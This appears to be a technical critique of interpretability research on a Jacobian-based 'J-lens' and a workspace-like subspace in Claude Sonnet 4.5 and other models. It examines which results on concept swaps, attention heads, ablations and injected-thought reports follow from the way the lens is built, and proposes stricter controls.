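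In 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer that fitted the new concept ranked first 76 times, and 101 times when the team doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The swap could fail this test, so its success with countries is evidence that several later computations use the same representation.

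The team also found that swaps tend to fail when the source concept is only weakly present in the activation. This follows from the swap's arithmetic. Its size is proportional to c_s − c_t, so it changes very little when the two coordinates are nearly equal. The failures with numbers therefore do not show that the model handles numbers outside its workspace. The team leaves open whether it does, or whether its representations of small numbers don't line up with the vectors for number tokens. Adding the target at a fixed strength would compare categories more fairly.

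The J-lens's advantage over other lenses is also partly predictable. On two-step questions, ablating J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating logit lens or tuned lens directions. A J-lens vector has the steepest average effect on its own word, so some advantage is expected. But this test measured the effect on the final answer, not on the intermediate word, so the formula doesn't guarantee the result.

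### Amplification by the next layer

Gurnee and colleagues also looked in the model's weights for signs of "broadcast", which in global workspace theory means that the workspace's contents are widely available. They took a direction of length 1, fed it alone into the next MLP block and measured the length of the output. The direction's MLP gain is this length divided by the median for random directions, so a typical random direction has a gain of 1.

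The gain of J-lens vectors is near 1 in roughly the first third of the network, rises to about 10 in the middle layers and falls again near the end. The team compared these vectors with the output weights of single neurons in the preceding MLP block, which are directions that the model writes to. The gain of these weights stays near 1 throughout. The team calls the measure rough because an MLP block normally receives a whole activation, and its response to one direction depends on the rest of that activation.

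The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so it favours directions that the later layers already amplify. This makes a gain of 10 less convincing as evidence that J-lens vectors have a special role.

A small example shows how strong this preference can be. Suppose the residual stream has 100 dimensions, and the later layers together stretch one of them by a factor of 10 and leave the other 99 unchanged, so J has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Let u be an output direction of length 1 with a component of 0.1 in each dimension. It need not correspond to any word.

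The lens vector for u is Jᵀu, which has a component of 1 in the stretched dimension and 0.1 in each of the others. The stretched dimension accounts for half of the vector's squared length, compared with 1 per cent for u. When the lens vector is scaled to length 1 and passed forward through J, its length becomes about 7.1, while an evenly spread vector of length 1 grows to 1.4. The lens vector therefore has five times the gain, even though this network has no words and no workspace.

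The same holds for any set of singular values σ. For an evenly spread u, the square of the lens vector's advantage is

average of σ⁴ / (average of σ²)²

which is never below 1 and equals 1 only when all the singular values are the same. The more unevenly the later layers treat different directions, the bigger the advantage.

Averaging over prompts can strengthen the preference for lasting effects. Wang and Reid point out that an average Jacobian is informative only where the Jacobians of individual prompts agree. Over many layers, most effects vary from prompt to prompt and cancel out in the average, leaving a few directions with consistent effects. In Qwen3.6-27B, the average Jacobian across 39 layers matched the model's top output token only 2 per cent of the time, yet it carried the concept "Italy", which the model had to infer from a riddle about a country shaped like a boot. This cancellation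 helps to explain why the lens works, but it also means that J-lens vectors favour directions whose effects last through many layers.

The example concerns all the later layers together, however, and the team measured only the next MLP block. The two are related. Leave attention aside and consider a single prompt. The next block adds its output to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is I + M, where I is the identity matrix and M is the Jacobian of the MLP. If v′ is the lens vector just after the block, the one just before it is

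v = v′ + Mᵀv′

The first part passes through the residual stream unchanged. The second is a combination of the input weights of the block's own neurons, so J-lens vectors have some connection to the next block by construction. If the second part is small, the connection adds little to the gain. The connection creates a risk of bias, but the size of that bias is unknown because the measurements don't separate the two parts.

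The early layers suggest that this bias cannot easily explain everything. In the first third of the network, the J-lens vectors are concentrated in a small part of the residual stream, which suggests that J_l treats directions very unevenly there. Based on the example, we would expect an especially high gain in those layers, but the measured gain is near 1. So the next block doesn't necessarily amplify what the later layers as a whole amplify. The high gain in the middle layers may well reflect something about the model, but nobody has measured how much of it the lens would produce anyway.

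The measurements of individual neurons have a similar problem. The team compared each neuron's input weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions from the adjacent layer. The share of neurons whose closest match was a J-lens vector rose from about 15 per cent in the early layers to 60–65 per cent in the middle ones. But the term Mᵀv′ consists of neuron input weights, so some match is expected.

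The layer below provides a better test, because its output weights play no part in the Jacobian from layer l onwards. J-lens vectors still overlap with those weights more than random directions do. As a possible explanation, Nanda suggests that training may strengthen a fairly arbitrary direction for a concept on any one prompt, but that the part aligned with the matching output word adds up over many prompts while the rest cancels. The overlap would then be a real property of the model, but it might appear in any trained language model, whether or not it has a workspace.

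### Features found without the lens

The team repeated the gain measurement on directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained tool that breaks activations down into sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Here the J-lens did not supply the directions, but it did sort them. Each feature's direction, read through the lens, gives every token a score. The team sorted features by the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above or below the rest:

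κ = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a κ of 0. One feature that responds to numerical limits and ranges has a κ of 20.9, and its top tokens are words for "limit" in several languages. A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop has a κ of 0.3, and its top tokens have no obvious connection to loops.

Gurnee and colleagues compared six groups of 2,000 features, from the top 1 per cent by kurtosis to the bottom half. The top group had the highest gain, while the bottom group's gain stayed near that of random directions. The top group also connected more widely to neurons than the bottom group. On the input side, it had up to 42 per cent of the neurons' closest matches and the bottom group had 6 per cent, compared with the one sixth expected by chance.

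Sorting by kurtosis partly repeats the original selection, because a feature scores highly if it resembles the J-lens vectors of a few tokens. Features that the later layers don't use are less likely to score highly, so the high-kurtosis group should contain more features that those layers use.

Still, kurtosis depends on the shape of the scores, not their size, so strong amplification alone doesn't make it high. In the 100-dimensional example, the stretched direction affects the scores of many output directions. If the unembedding rows were spread more or less at random, its scores would form roughly a bell curve, with a κ near 0. A single amplified direction shared by all words therefore cannot explain the gain of the high-kurtosis features. This makes the SAE result better evidence than the gain of the J-lens vectors.

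In the first of the middle layers, the top group's gain exceeds that of the J-lens vectors. The team takes this as a sign that the lens, which is limited to single tokens, captures only part of the model's workspace. It could also mean that an SAE feature contains more of an amplified direction than a J-lens vector does, and less of the other material that the averaged Jacobian mixes in. Both explanations could be true, and both imply that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

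### Attention heads that carry words forward

Broadcast to other positions depends on attention. Each attention block contains many heads, and each head has a matrix W_OV that determines what it writes at one position when it attends to another. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in carrying J-lens vectors, using two measures:

- Gain is the average length of W_OV·v for the vectors in question, relative to random directions.
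- Label preservation is high when the head's output for "spider" is closer to the "spider" vector than to the vectors for other words. The team subtracts the result for random directions, so a head that copies everything scores zero.

They ranked the heads in the middle layers on both measures, scored each head by the worse of its two ranks and called the best 1 per cent "broadcast heads". Choosing heads by a score and then reporting that score would make any set of directions look good, so the team chose a separate 1 per cent for each of five comparison sets: three groups of SAE features, the output weights of MLP neurons and a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. The heads chosen for the J-lens vectors stood out from the others on both measures.

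The formula makes some of this likely. An activation can affect words at later positions only through attention heads, and the J-lens counts those effects. If v′ is a word's lens vector in the layer that a head writes to, its lens vector in the layer the head reads from contains some multiple of W_OVᵀv′. When this part passes through the head, it becomes W_OV·W_OVᵀv′, and its inner product with v′ is

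v′ · W_OV·W_OVᵀv′ = |W_OVᵀv′|²

This is also a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The "spider" vector therefore already contains something that the head turns back towards "spider", which tends to raise both the gain and the label preservation. Any one head may contribute little, but the team selected the most extreme 1 per cent.

Gurnee and colleagues already have a variant of the J-lens that could reduce this problem. It counts only effects on the current token and cuts attention between positions, so its vectors contain no information about how heads carry words forward. If the same heads stood out for those vectors, the formula would be a much less likely explanation. They tested how well their variants reveal intermediate concepts and how much ablating them changes the output, but did not report broadcast measurements for them.

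They did test what the broadcast heads do by switching them off. As a control, they switched off equally large random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the likeliest next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected thought (0.54 with all heads on) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |

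The change in the J-lens readout is unsurprising, since the team chose these heads because they carry J-lens vectors and then measured the effect with the same lens. The fall in reports is more informative because it appears in the model's words. It shows that a small set of heads carries most of the information about an injected concept from the user's message to the answer, while the model still makes most of its ordinary predictions without them.

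But the experiment injects J-lens vectors and then removes the heads that best carry them, so some fall was likely. Random heads are also a weak control, because the team hadn't selected them for carrying anything. Removing the heads chosen for one of the comparison sets, such as the SAE features with moderate kurtosis, would be a more informative test.

Switching off the broadcast heads also made the model describe experiences in less vivid language. The effect was about a third as large as that of ablating the J-space. Switching off the random heads had almost no effect. This test involves no injected vector, so it is further evidence that the broadcast heads matter to the model's behaviour.

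### Rotating before or after the lens

Of the comparisons, the rotated copy comes closest to testing for built-in effects. The team applied one random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which keeps their lengths and the angles between them. If J-lens vectors did well only because they crowd together, the rotated copy should do equally well. It did not do as well on the attention heads, which rules out that explanation for them. The team did not report a rotated copy for MLP gain.

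But the rotation also destroys any alignment between the vectors and the later weights, whether that alignment comes from the lens or from the model. In the 100-dimensional example, the lens vector has a gain of 7.1 because half of its squared length lies in the stretched dimension. After a random rotation, typically about 1 per cent of its squared length lies there, and its gain is around 1.4. The original would therefore outperform the rotated copy by a wide margin even in a network with no workspace.

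A stricter control would apply the rotation before the lens. One would replace the token rows w_x with arbitrary output directions and pass those through the same averaged Jacobian:

- J-lens vector: J_lᵀ w_x
- The team's control: R J_lᵀ w_x
- Stricter control: J_lᵀ R w_x

Here R is the random rotation. The stricter control keeps the lens's preference for amplified directions and removes only the connection to particular words. In the example, it would also have a gain of about 7.1, which would show that words have no special role. If arbitrary output directions in Sonnet 4.5 had a gain of 9, most of the reported tenfold gain would come from how the lens is built, whereas a gain of 2 would mean that words matter a great deal.

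Choosing the control's output directions by random rotation could make the control too easy to beat. The unembedding rows are unlikely to be spread evenly over all dimensions, so a random rotation may point to parts of the output that the model hardly uses. Random mixtures of token rows with the same overall spread would avoid this.

But if an MLP block were linear, the mixtures would have nearly the same average squared gain as the word vectors, because that average depends only on the spread of the vectors. A difference could come only from the block's nonlinear response. Gain is therefore better evidence that J-lens vectors lie in a heavily used part of the residual stream than that individual words matter. The mixtures would be more useful for testing label preservation, which depends on keeping each vector distinct.

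No published study appears to have run this control. Gurnee and colleagues do not report it, and the experiments that Nanda lists in the Qwen replication include no broadcast measurements. Anyone who has already computed J_l could run the control with little extra work, since it needs only new output directions and the same measurements.

The table sorts the results by how far they follow from the formula. "Made likely" means the way the lens is built favours the result, but nobody has measured by how much.

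| Result | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A push or swap makes the target word itself likelier | Implied on average, for small changes | The effect is a squared length |
| J-lens rankings match the output near the last layer | Implied | The lens becomes almost the same as the output step |
| Swaps do little when the source concept is weak | Implied | The swap itself is small |
| The target reaches the top five in 88% of report swaps | Not implied | The formula gives a direction, not a size |
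| The model reports an injected word | Made likely | The lens counts effects on later words, but Huginn never did this |
| It reports the word only when asked | Not implied | The formula leaves the position open, though an even push could look similar |
| Swapping an unspoken step changes the answer | Not implied | The answer is a different word, and the timing counts against simple overlap |
| One swap changes the answers to several questions | Not implied | It failed in all 48 trials with numbers |
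| J-lens vectors have high MLP gain and match neuron inputs | Made likely | The lens favours directions that later layers amplify |
| J-lens vectors match neuron outputs in the layer below | Not implied | Those weights are not in the formula, though training may align them |
| High-kurtosis SAE features have high gain | Made likely | The lens sorts the features but does not supply them |
| Some heads carry and preserve J-lens vectors | Made likely | The vectors already include what heads carry forward |
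| Removing those heads reduces reports of injected thoughts | Made likely | The team chose the heads for carrying the same kind of vector |

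## Does the part of a representation that the tool leaves out do less?

In the experiments discussed so far, the J-lens either supplied the directions under test or sorted them. Gurnee and colleagues also ran experiments that start with a concept vector built without the lens, by averaging activations. They split this vector into its J-space component and the remainder, then compare the effects of each. If a small J-space component produced most of the vector's effect and a large remainder produced almost none, this would suggest that the J-space has a special role in the model. But the lens still determines how the vector is split, so the two parts differ in some ways before anyone tests them.

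### Splitting a concept that the model reports

To get a vector for rugby, for example, the team records the residual stream just before the model answers "Tell me about rugby" and subtracts the average over 100 other concepts. The approach comes from research on introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected vectors for known concepts into a model's activations and found that the model could sometimes notice and name the concepts.

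The team then uses 16 J-lens vectors to find the concept vector's J-space component. This component accounts for a median of only 6–7 per cent of the vector's variance, leaving about 93 per cent in the remainder.

The team repeated its verbal-report experiments with these parts. When the model had to name an item such as a sport, the team swapped concepts along either the components or the remainders, keeping every change the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials with the components, 5 per cent with the remainders and 88 per cent with pure J-lens vectors. In the injected-thought experiment, the component produced reports nearly as often as a J-lens vector. The remainder seldom produced any, even at several times the strength.

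Much of this gap follows from the split. Call the concept vector m, its component p and its remainder r, so that m = p + r. Because p is the best fit, r is at right angles to each J-lens vector that p contains. If v_x is one of these vectors, then

v_x · r = 0, and therefore v_x · p = v_x · m

A small push changes the average score of the word x by the inner product of that push with v_x. The component therefore has all of the concept vector's average effect on x, and the remainder has none.

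For example, suppose that in two dimensions the J-lens vector for "rugby" is (1, 0) and the concept vector is (0.26, 0.97). The concept vector's component along the J-lens vector is (0.26, 0), which accounts for about 7 per cent of its squared length, and the remainder is (0, 0.97). Although the remainder is much longer, pushing along it does not change the average score of "rugby". The same would happen in a network with random weights.

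In the real experiment, the team's method only approximates the best fit, and "rugby" may not be among the 16 words it selects for the rugby vector. The remainder of the "soccer" vector may also overlap with the J-lens vector for "rugby", and the changes are large enough for the model's nonlinear layers to matter. So we should expect the remainder to be weak, but we can't infer from the split that it will succeed in exactly 5 per cent of trials.

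Because the experiment gives both parts the same magnitude, it shows which part is stronger per unit of length, but not how much each contributes when the model represents the concept without intervention. If the component accounts for 6.5 per cent of the original vector's squared length, the remainder is √(93.5/6.5), or about 3.8, times as long as the component. The remainder would then contribute more even if the component were three times as strong per unit of length, assuming that effects simply add up.

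The remainder could have had its small effect indirectly, if later layers computed the concept from it and wrote the concept into the J-space. To check this, the team clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates, holding them at the values they have without any intervention, at every position and layer. Under the clamp, the remainder's effect fell to zero in the swap experiment and nearly to zero in the injected-thought experiment.

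But near the end of the network, a word's J-lens coordinate is almost the same as its output score. Clamping the coordinate for "rugby" there largely prevents its score from changing, whatever route the concept took through the model. The clamp is therefore weak evidence that reports depend on the J-space.

### Splitting an unspoken step

The team's second splitting experiment largely avoids this problem, because the word it measures is not the name of the concept. Answering each prompt requires a fact that the prompt doesn't state, such as that the country in question is China. The team swaps China for France and checks whether the model gives the answer that fits France.

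The team builds a vector, which it calls a probe, for the unspoken fact. It averages activations over prompts that imply the fact in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracts the average over all the facts. This time the component combines 25 J-lens vectors and accounts for roughly 10–15 per cent of the probe's variance.

| What the team swapped | Prompts where the answer changed to fit the new concept (n = 90) |
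|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space components of the probes | 61% |
| Remainders of the probes | 28% |
| Remainders, with the concept's J-lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

With 90 prompts, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 61 and 28 per cent. The gap also doesn't follow from the formula, which covers the word "France" but not the country's capital or currency. The remainder can affect the answer even though it is at right angles to the J-lens vectors for "France" and related words, so the model could have relied on it but mostly didn't.

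Swapping a single J-lens vector for each country worked just as well as swapping the whole component, which combines 25 vectors. So although the component has room for "Paris" alongside "France", any answers it contains can't have added much to the effect.

Nanda considers another explanation, in which the model never takes two steps. If a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, "champagne" might activate a general direction for Frenchness while the rest of the prompt activates a direction for capital cities. Adding the two would give "Paris". He thinks this is unlikely because, in the comparison above, swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer. But on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well.

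The more serious objection is that the component may matter because later layers respond strongly to it, whether or not it has anything to do with words. J-lens vectors are weighted towards directions that later layers amplify. If a direction has no effect on later layers, no J-lens vector contains any of it, so any part of the probe in that direction ends up in the remainder.

Suppose the component accounts for 12 per cent of a probe's squared length and the remainder for 88 per cent, but 80 of those 88 points are in directions that later layers do not use. Only 8 points of the remainder can then affect the answer, compared with 12 points of the component. The remainder would affect the answer less despite having about seven times the squared length, even if the useful directions had no connection to words.

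The clamp is more informative here than in the experiments on report, because it fixes the concept's coordinates but leaves the answer free to change. The fall from 28 to 6 per cent suggests that the remainder works mainly by bringing the new concept into the J-space. However, the clamp also keeps the original concept, China, at its usual strength in the J-space, which could outweigh any effect the remainder has by another route. A fairer version would hold the coordinates at neutral values, such as their averages over many countries, so that neither China nor France had an advantage in the J-space.

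### A split that could decide

To separate the two explanations, one could take a second component out of the remainder, using arbitrary output directions passed through the same averaged Jacobian instead of J-lens vectors for words. This is like the control proposed above for MLP gain. The second component should match the first in length and in average effect on the final layer. If the remainder contained too little for this, one could shrink the first component until the two matched.

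Both components would then come from the same probe and produce equally strong responses in later layers, but only one would consist of words. If swapping the wordless component also changed the answer on about 60 per cent of prompts, the strength of the response would explain the team's result. If it changed the answer on only 10 per cent, the connection with words would matter. The experiment should use unspoken steps, because in a test of verbal report the second component would again be at right angles to the word being measured.

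*Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* reports an informal experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, that comes fairly close to this. It splits concept vectors using the top-ranked directions of the averaged Jacobian, which needn't correspond to words. The top 200 directions accounted for 6.1 per cent of the vectors' variance, about the same share as the J-space component in Claude. Injecting this part for 16 concepts never led the model to name the concept, while injecting the remainder did so about half the time.

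The author then tried other boundaries and settled on 2,000 directions. With this split, the model named the concept 80 per cent of the time from the component and never from the remainder. The author chose this boundary because it gave the cleanest separation, so the separation is not independent evidence that reports come from one side. The result at 200 directions is more useful because it suggests that a strong average effect on the final layer isn't enough to make something reportable, which counts somewhat against the objection above.

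The Llama experiment also shows that a remainder can strongly affect the model's output. Injecting it on neutral text raised the log-probability of the concept's word by 13.7 to 21.1 nats on average, which multiplies the word's probability by at least 800,000. Yet the model didn't name the concept when asked what it had detected.

### Using one concept in several ways

The swaps between countries, months, animals and number words, described above, test whether many processes can use the same content. Of the 192 trials, 76 succeeded. Countries accounted for 42 of the successes, months and animals for the other 34 (from 96 trials), and numbers for none. Most animal swaps failed. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new answer often appeared lower in its list of candidates. This suggests that many of the failed swaps moved the model toward the new answer, but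 not enough to change its output.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the differences between categories to workspace loading. This is the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the J-lens vector of the original concept, averaged over the relevant positions in a run without intervention. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest, and loading predicted success well.

This could be a real finding, because the team can measure loading before the swap. A researcher could choose a loading threshold using some concepts and then predict which swaps will succeed for others. The prediction should hold within each category as well as across categories, since countries and numbers differ in many other ways. It should also hold when every swap has the same strength. Otherwise, the result would partly follow from the arithmetic described earlier, in which a weakly present concept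 produces a small swap.

If researchers use the result of a swap to decide whether a concept was in the workspace, counting it as present when the swap succeeds and absent when it fails, no trial can count against the idea that the workspace's contents are widely available.

Sonnet 4.5 solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by way of 21 and 42, which both appear in the J-lens. Swapping 21 for 63 made the answer 133 much more likely, as expected if the model doubles 63 and adds 7. Swapping 42 for 63 made the answer 70 much more likely, as expected if the model only adds 7. The model therefore seems to use 63 differently depending on which step it replaces. This is good evidence of flexible use, although it comes from a single prompt, and it shows that swaps can work with numbers.

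Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, even though "seventeen" also appeared when the team decomposed the activations into J-lens vectors. The team concludes that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. Another possibility is that the model had already used the two numbers before the swap, which the team applied only in the upper half of the network.

Researchers can explain a failed swap by saying that the concept's loading was too low, if the concept is missing from the J-lens, or that the task used some other representation, if the concept is present. Either explanation may be correct in a given case, but together they cover every possible failure. The claim is therefore testable only if researchers say in advance which tasks should use the J-space.

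Researchers can also check whether a concept has low loading because the lens missed it. The team built a "template lens" for words without a J-lens vector, such as "Tchaikovsky". It derives a word's vector from the model's average activations just before the word would appear. When the team used these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of the names did not produce this change.

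Across 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps worked much less often when the concepts' names were several tokens long, while template swaps worked about equally well for short and long names. The model evidently used representations that the J-lens missed. Repeating the 48 failed number trials with template vectors would help show whether the lens also caused those failures.

### Tasks that continue without the J-space

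According to global workspace theory, routine work goes on without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. They asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. In each case, they swapped the language for another across the tokens of the question.

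After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across the eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or required reasoning from it, and had little effect on the other tasks.

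The change in the language's name is close to what the formula implies. A better comparison is between saying "hello" and continuing the passage, since both require the model to produce words in the right language but not to name it. "Spanish" also appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so low loading doesn't explain why the continuation stayed the same. The two tasks seem to rely on different information.

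This doesn't necessarily mean that one of them uses a workspace. When the model continues the passage, it can also take the language from the passage's Spanish words, which the swap on the question leaves unchanged. It can notice an inserted sentence by comparing the sentences with each other. Extending the swap to the passage would show whether the J-space matters when the model has no unchanged text to use.

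In the team's other example, the model reads a passage with line breaks at a fixed width, then either continues the passage, says how many characters a line contains, or gives the first letter of that number. In one passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens when the model was continuing the text. They appeared at 20 positions when it had to report the count, and at more when it had to give the first letter.

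The team swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The reported count changed from 46 to 65, and its first letter from F to S, but the line breaks did not move. The results were similar across 11 passages. The change from F to S is impressive because the model gives the letter without writing the number, so the swap must have affected a step before the answer.

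The unchanged line breaks are less informative. If the J-lens coordinates for the numbers are near zero, swapping them changes almost nothing, so we would expect the same line breaks. The evidence that line breaking bypasses the J-space is therefore mostly that the numbers are missing from the J-lens. In the language experiment, "Spanish" was present, so there was something to swap.

Another experiment produced an effect in the opposite direction from the one the formula suggests. The model read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either that country or a different one. The team ablated the J-lens vector for the implied country, here "France", which should make the word less likely on average.

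Ablating a concept's representation in the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say the word. Ablating it in the earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name the implied concept, but made the model about five times as likely to say the word when supposed to avoid it. The team had picked 63 items on which the model originally did well, so any disturbance would probably have caused some decline. But an equally large change involving another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. The model seems to use the early representation of "France" to avoid saying "France". A simple disposition to say the word would not explain this.

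### Ablating the J-space across fourteen tasks

The swaps change one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, the team removed the activation's projection onto each of the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. It ran light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation, which covered different ranges of layers. It did not ablate the vectors for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect the model's reasoning and not merely prevent it from saying the answer.

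Under heavy ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero, while predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions. The results on the fourteen tasks varied widely:

- Five tasks were almost unaffected: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging grammar (CoLA) and picking the odd one out.
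- Seven fell well below the score of the smaller Haiku 4.5: two-step questions, analogies, a Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets and factual questions without answer options (TriviaQA).
- The other two used the same school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The model coped much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

As a control, the team ablated random directions in the medium range of layers. If they removed ten random directions, the control was weak. In a residual stream with, say, 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions would contain on average only about 0.2 per cent of an activation's squared length. The J-lens vectors were chosen because they were active, so ablating them removes more. In its study of how the model describes experiences, the team used controls that changed the activation as much as the J-space ablation did, and the model's language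 stayed near normal. Similar controls would make the comparison across the fourteen tasks more convincing.

The ablation also spares the model's ten likeliest next tokens, which may protect some tasks more than others. When the model is about to classify a review, "positive" and "negative" are probably both among those ten, so the ablation leaves them in place. In a two-step question, "spider" is unlikely to be the next token, so the ablation removes it. Sentiment classification may survive because the ablation preserves the words it needs. This can't explain all the differences between tasks, since the next word of a translation is usually a likely token too, and translation still suffered. The team could check by reporting how much of the activation the ablation removed in each task.

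Long answers also give the ablation more chances to cause an error. If it spoiled 2 per cent of tokens at random, a one-token answer would survive 98 per cent of the time, but a 50-token answer would survive only 36 per cent of the time. This could explain some of the difference between a multiple-choice answer and a sonnet. But two-step questions have short answers and failed almost completely, while the mathematics problems became more robust when the answers were longer. The team's explanation, that writing down the steps reduces the need to hold them in the J-space, fits the mathematics results better than accumulated errors do.

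Nanda points out that ablating a J-lens vector removes only part of a concept, because the vector approximates the direction the model uses. The model might therefore still be able to do a task using what is left. The vector also contains content unrelated to the concept, so removing it may harm performance on a task that doesn't depend on the concept. Success or failure on a single task therefore doesn't settle whether the task depends on the concept, and differences between tasks are informative only if there was some reason to expect them.

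### What makes a task automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues describe many of the unaffected tasks as "automatic", by analogy with things people do without deliberate focus. They add that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automaticity in a language model. This would be a legitimate way to use the word, but it would make the selectivity claim true by definition, because any task that turned out to need the J-space would no longer count as automatic.

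To test the claim, researchers need other reasons for calling a task automatic. Such reasons are easy to find for people. In Anthropic's examples, we adjust our posture and control our breathing without noticing. The table lists the reasons available for the model's tasks.

| Task | Reason for the label, apart from the J-space | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a passage in its language | Automatic: ordinary text prediction | Swap had little effect |
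| Noticing a change of language | Automatic: people notice without trying | Swap had little effect |
| Breaking lines at the right width | Automatic: part of ordinary text prediction | No effect, but there was little to swap |
| Naming the language or the line width | Not automatic: the prompt asks for a report | Answers changed |
| Naming an author, or the first letter of the count | Not automatic: an unspoken fact needs a further step | Answers changed |
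| Two-step questions | Not automatic: an unspoken fact needs a further step | Near zero under heavy ablation |
| Most of the other ablation tasks | Only a broad description of the kind of task | Mixed |

The language and line-width experiments can test selectivity because their labels come from outside the J-space. The team derives its prediction from global workspace theory and says it chose tasks where the distinction is clear. If the swap had made the model continue the Spanish passage in French, that would have counted against the claim. Two-step questions also have an independent label, although the team used them to check that the ablation worked.

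The labels for most of the other ablation tasks are much less clear. The team includes one-step factual recall among the tasks that seem automatic, yet after the ablation the model did badly on TriviaQA, which asks for facts. It kept its score on MMLU, an exam that most people would have to think about. Its performance held up on picking the odd one out but not on completing analogies, although both involve comparing concepts. Anyone sorting these tasks by intuition would probably have gotten several wrong.

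The team acknowledges that it cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. As a possible basis for prediction, Nanda suggests that a concept many parts of the model use should have a shared direction, but the model may store a concept in some other way if only one circuit reads it. Researchers could also rank tasks by how often they occur in the training data, or by how much performance drops when the model has to work out a sum at the same time without writing it down. If they made the ranking before ablating the J-space, and performance on a highly practised task then collapsed, that would be evidence against selectivity.

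## What can be concluded when the tool also measures the outcome?

Most of the swap and ablation experiments measured the outcome from what the model wrote. Another group used the J-lens itself to measure the outcome, counting a concept as present if its word ranked high enough. Sharing the instrument in this way can make the evaluation circular, and testing on new prompts cannot remove that circularity.

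### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

To test directed modulation, the ability to hold a concept in mind on instruction, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to "concentrate on citrus fruits" while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked nearly as high. At other layers, the lens showed words for the mental task, such as "imagine" and "thinking". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven".

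In larger trials, the team counted a concept as present if it ranked first at any layer and position. This rule gives each trial many chances to succeed, but the concept almost never appeared without an instruction, so the lens evidently doesn't produce "orange" by accident.

But the prompts without an instruction also didn't name the concept, so the comparison combines the effect of naming it with the effect of asking the model to think about it. An appendix separates the two by adding prompts that mention the concept without giving any instruction about it. For both concepts and arithmetic, the target appeared in the readout on most trials when it was only mentioned, and slightly more often when the model was told to focus on it. Telling the model *not* to think about the target had about the same effect as mentioning it. The target appeared much less often only when the prompt called it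 irrelevant to the task.

This lens should show a strong effect of mention, because it detects words that the model is disposed to say later, and a word that has just come up in a text is more likely to come up again. The drop after "irrelevant" is better evidence that instructions matter, although it could also mean that the model predicts an irrelevant topic won't return. The counting rule may also hide part of the effect of focusing. If a mention already succeeds on most trials, focusing can raise the success rate only a little. Counting the positions at which the word appears might reveal a larger difference.

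An outcome measured without the lens would help more. Suppose the model has to work out 3² − 2 while copying and then give the result plus one. If replacing "seven" with "five" during the copying changed the later answer from eight to six, the model must have been keeping the value for later use. If the answer stayed at eight, the "seven" in the readout may have played no part in producing it.

The team also varied the task without naming a concept. The model read the same passage after being asked for either the next word or that word's part of speech. "Adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions when the model was asked for the part of speech, and at none when it was asked for the next word, even though it correctly answered with an adjective, "unacceptable". Verb tense, dialect, tone and other properties gave similar results. But when asked for the part of speech, the model is about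 to answer "adjective", so a lens for words it is disposed to output should show that word. The line-width experiment is more convincing here, because the number appeared in the lens even when the model had to give only the number's first letter.

### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

An instruction may change the whole activation, while the lens shows only the part that has a name. To check, the team gave the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They also told it to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense, a noun as a verb, and a lowercase word in capitals, using 24 stimuli for each category. The model also read real examples, such as Python code.

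While the model read each stimulus, the team recorded the lens score for the property's name, such as "python", and the score of a probe for the property itself. The team built the probe by subtracting the model's average activation on real negative examples from its average on real positive ones, then removed the probe's J-space component using 25 J-lens vectors. The table gives each score's change from its level without an instruction, in standard deviations.

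| What the model read | Lens score for the name | Probe for the property |
|---|---|---|
| Original stimulus with an instruction to imagine | Typically rose by several | Changed by about one or less |
| Real example of the property | Rose in some categories only | Rose by three to six |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is especially responsive to instructions. Their result rules out one explanation of the lens reading, that the model processes the JavaScript as though it were real Python. It is much weaker evidence that nothing else in the activation responds to the instruction.

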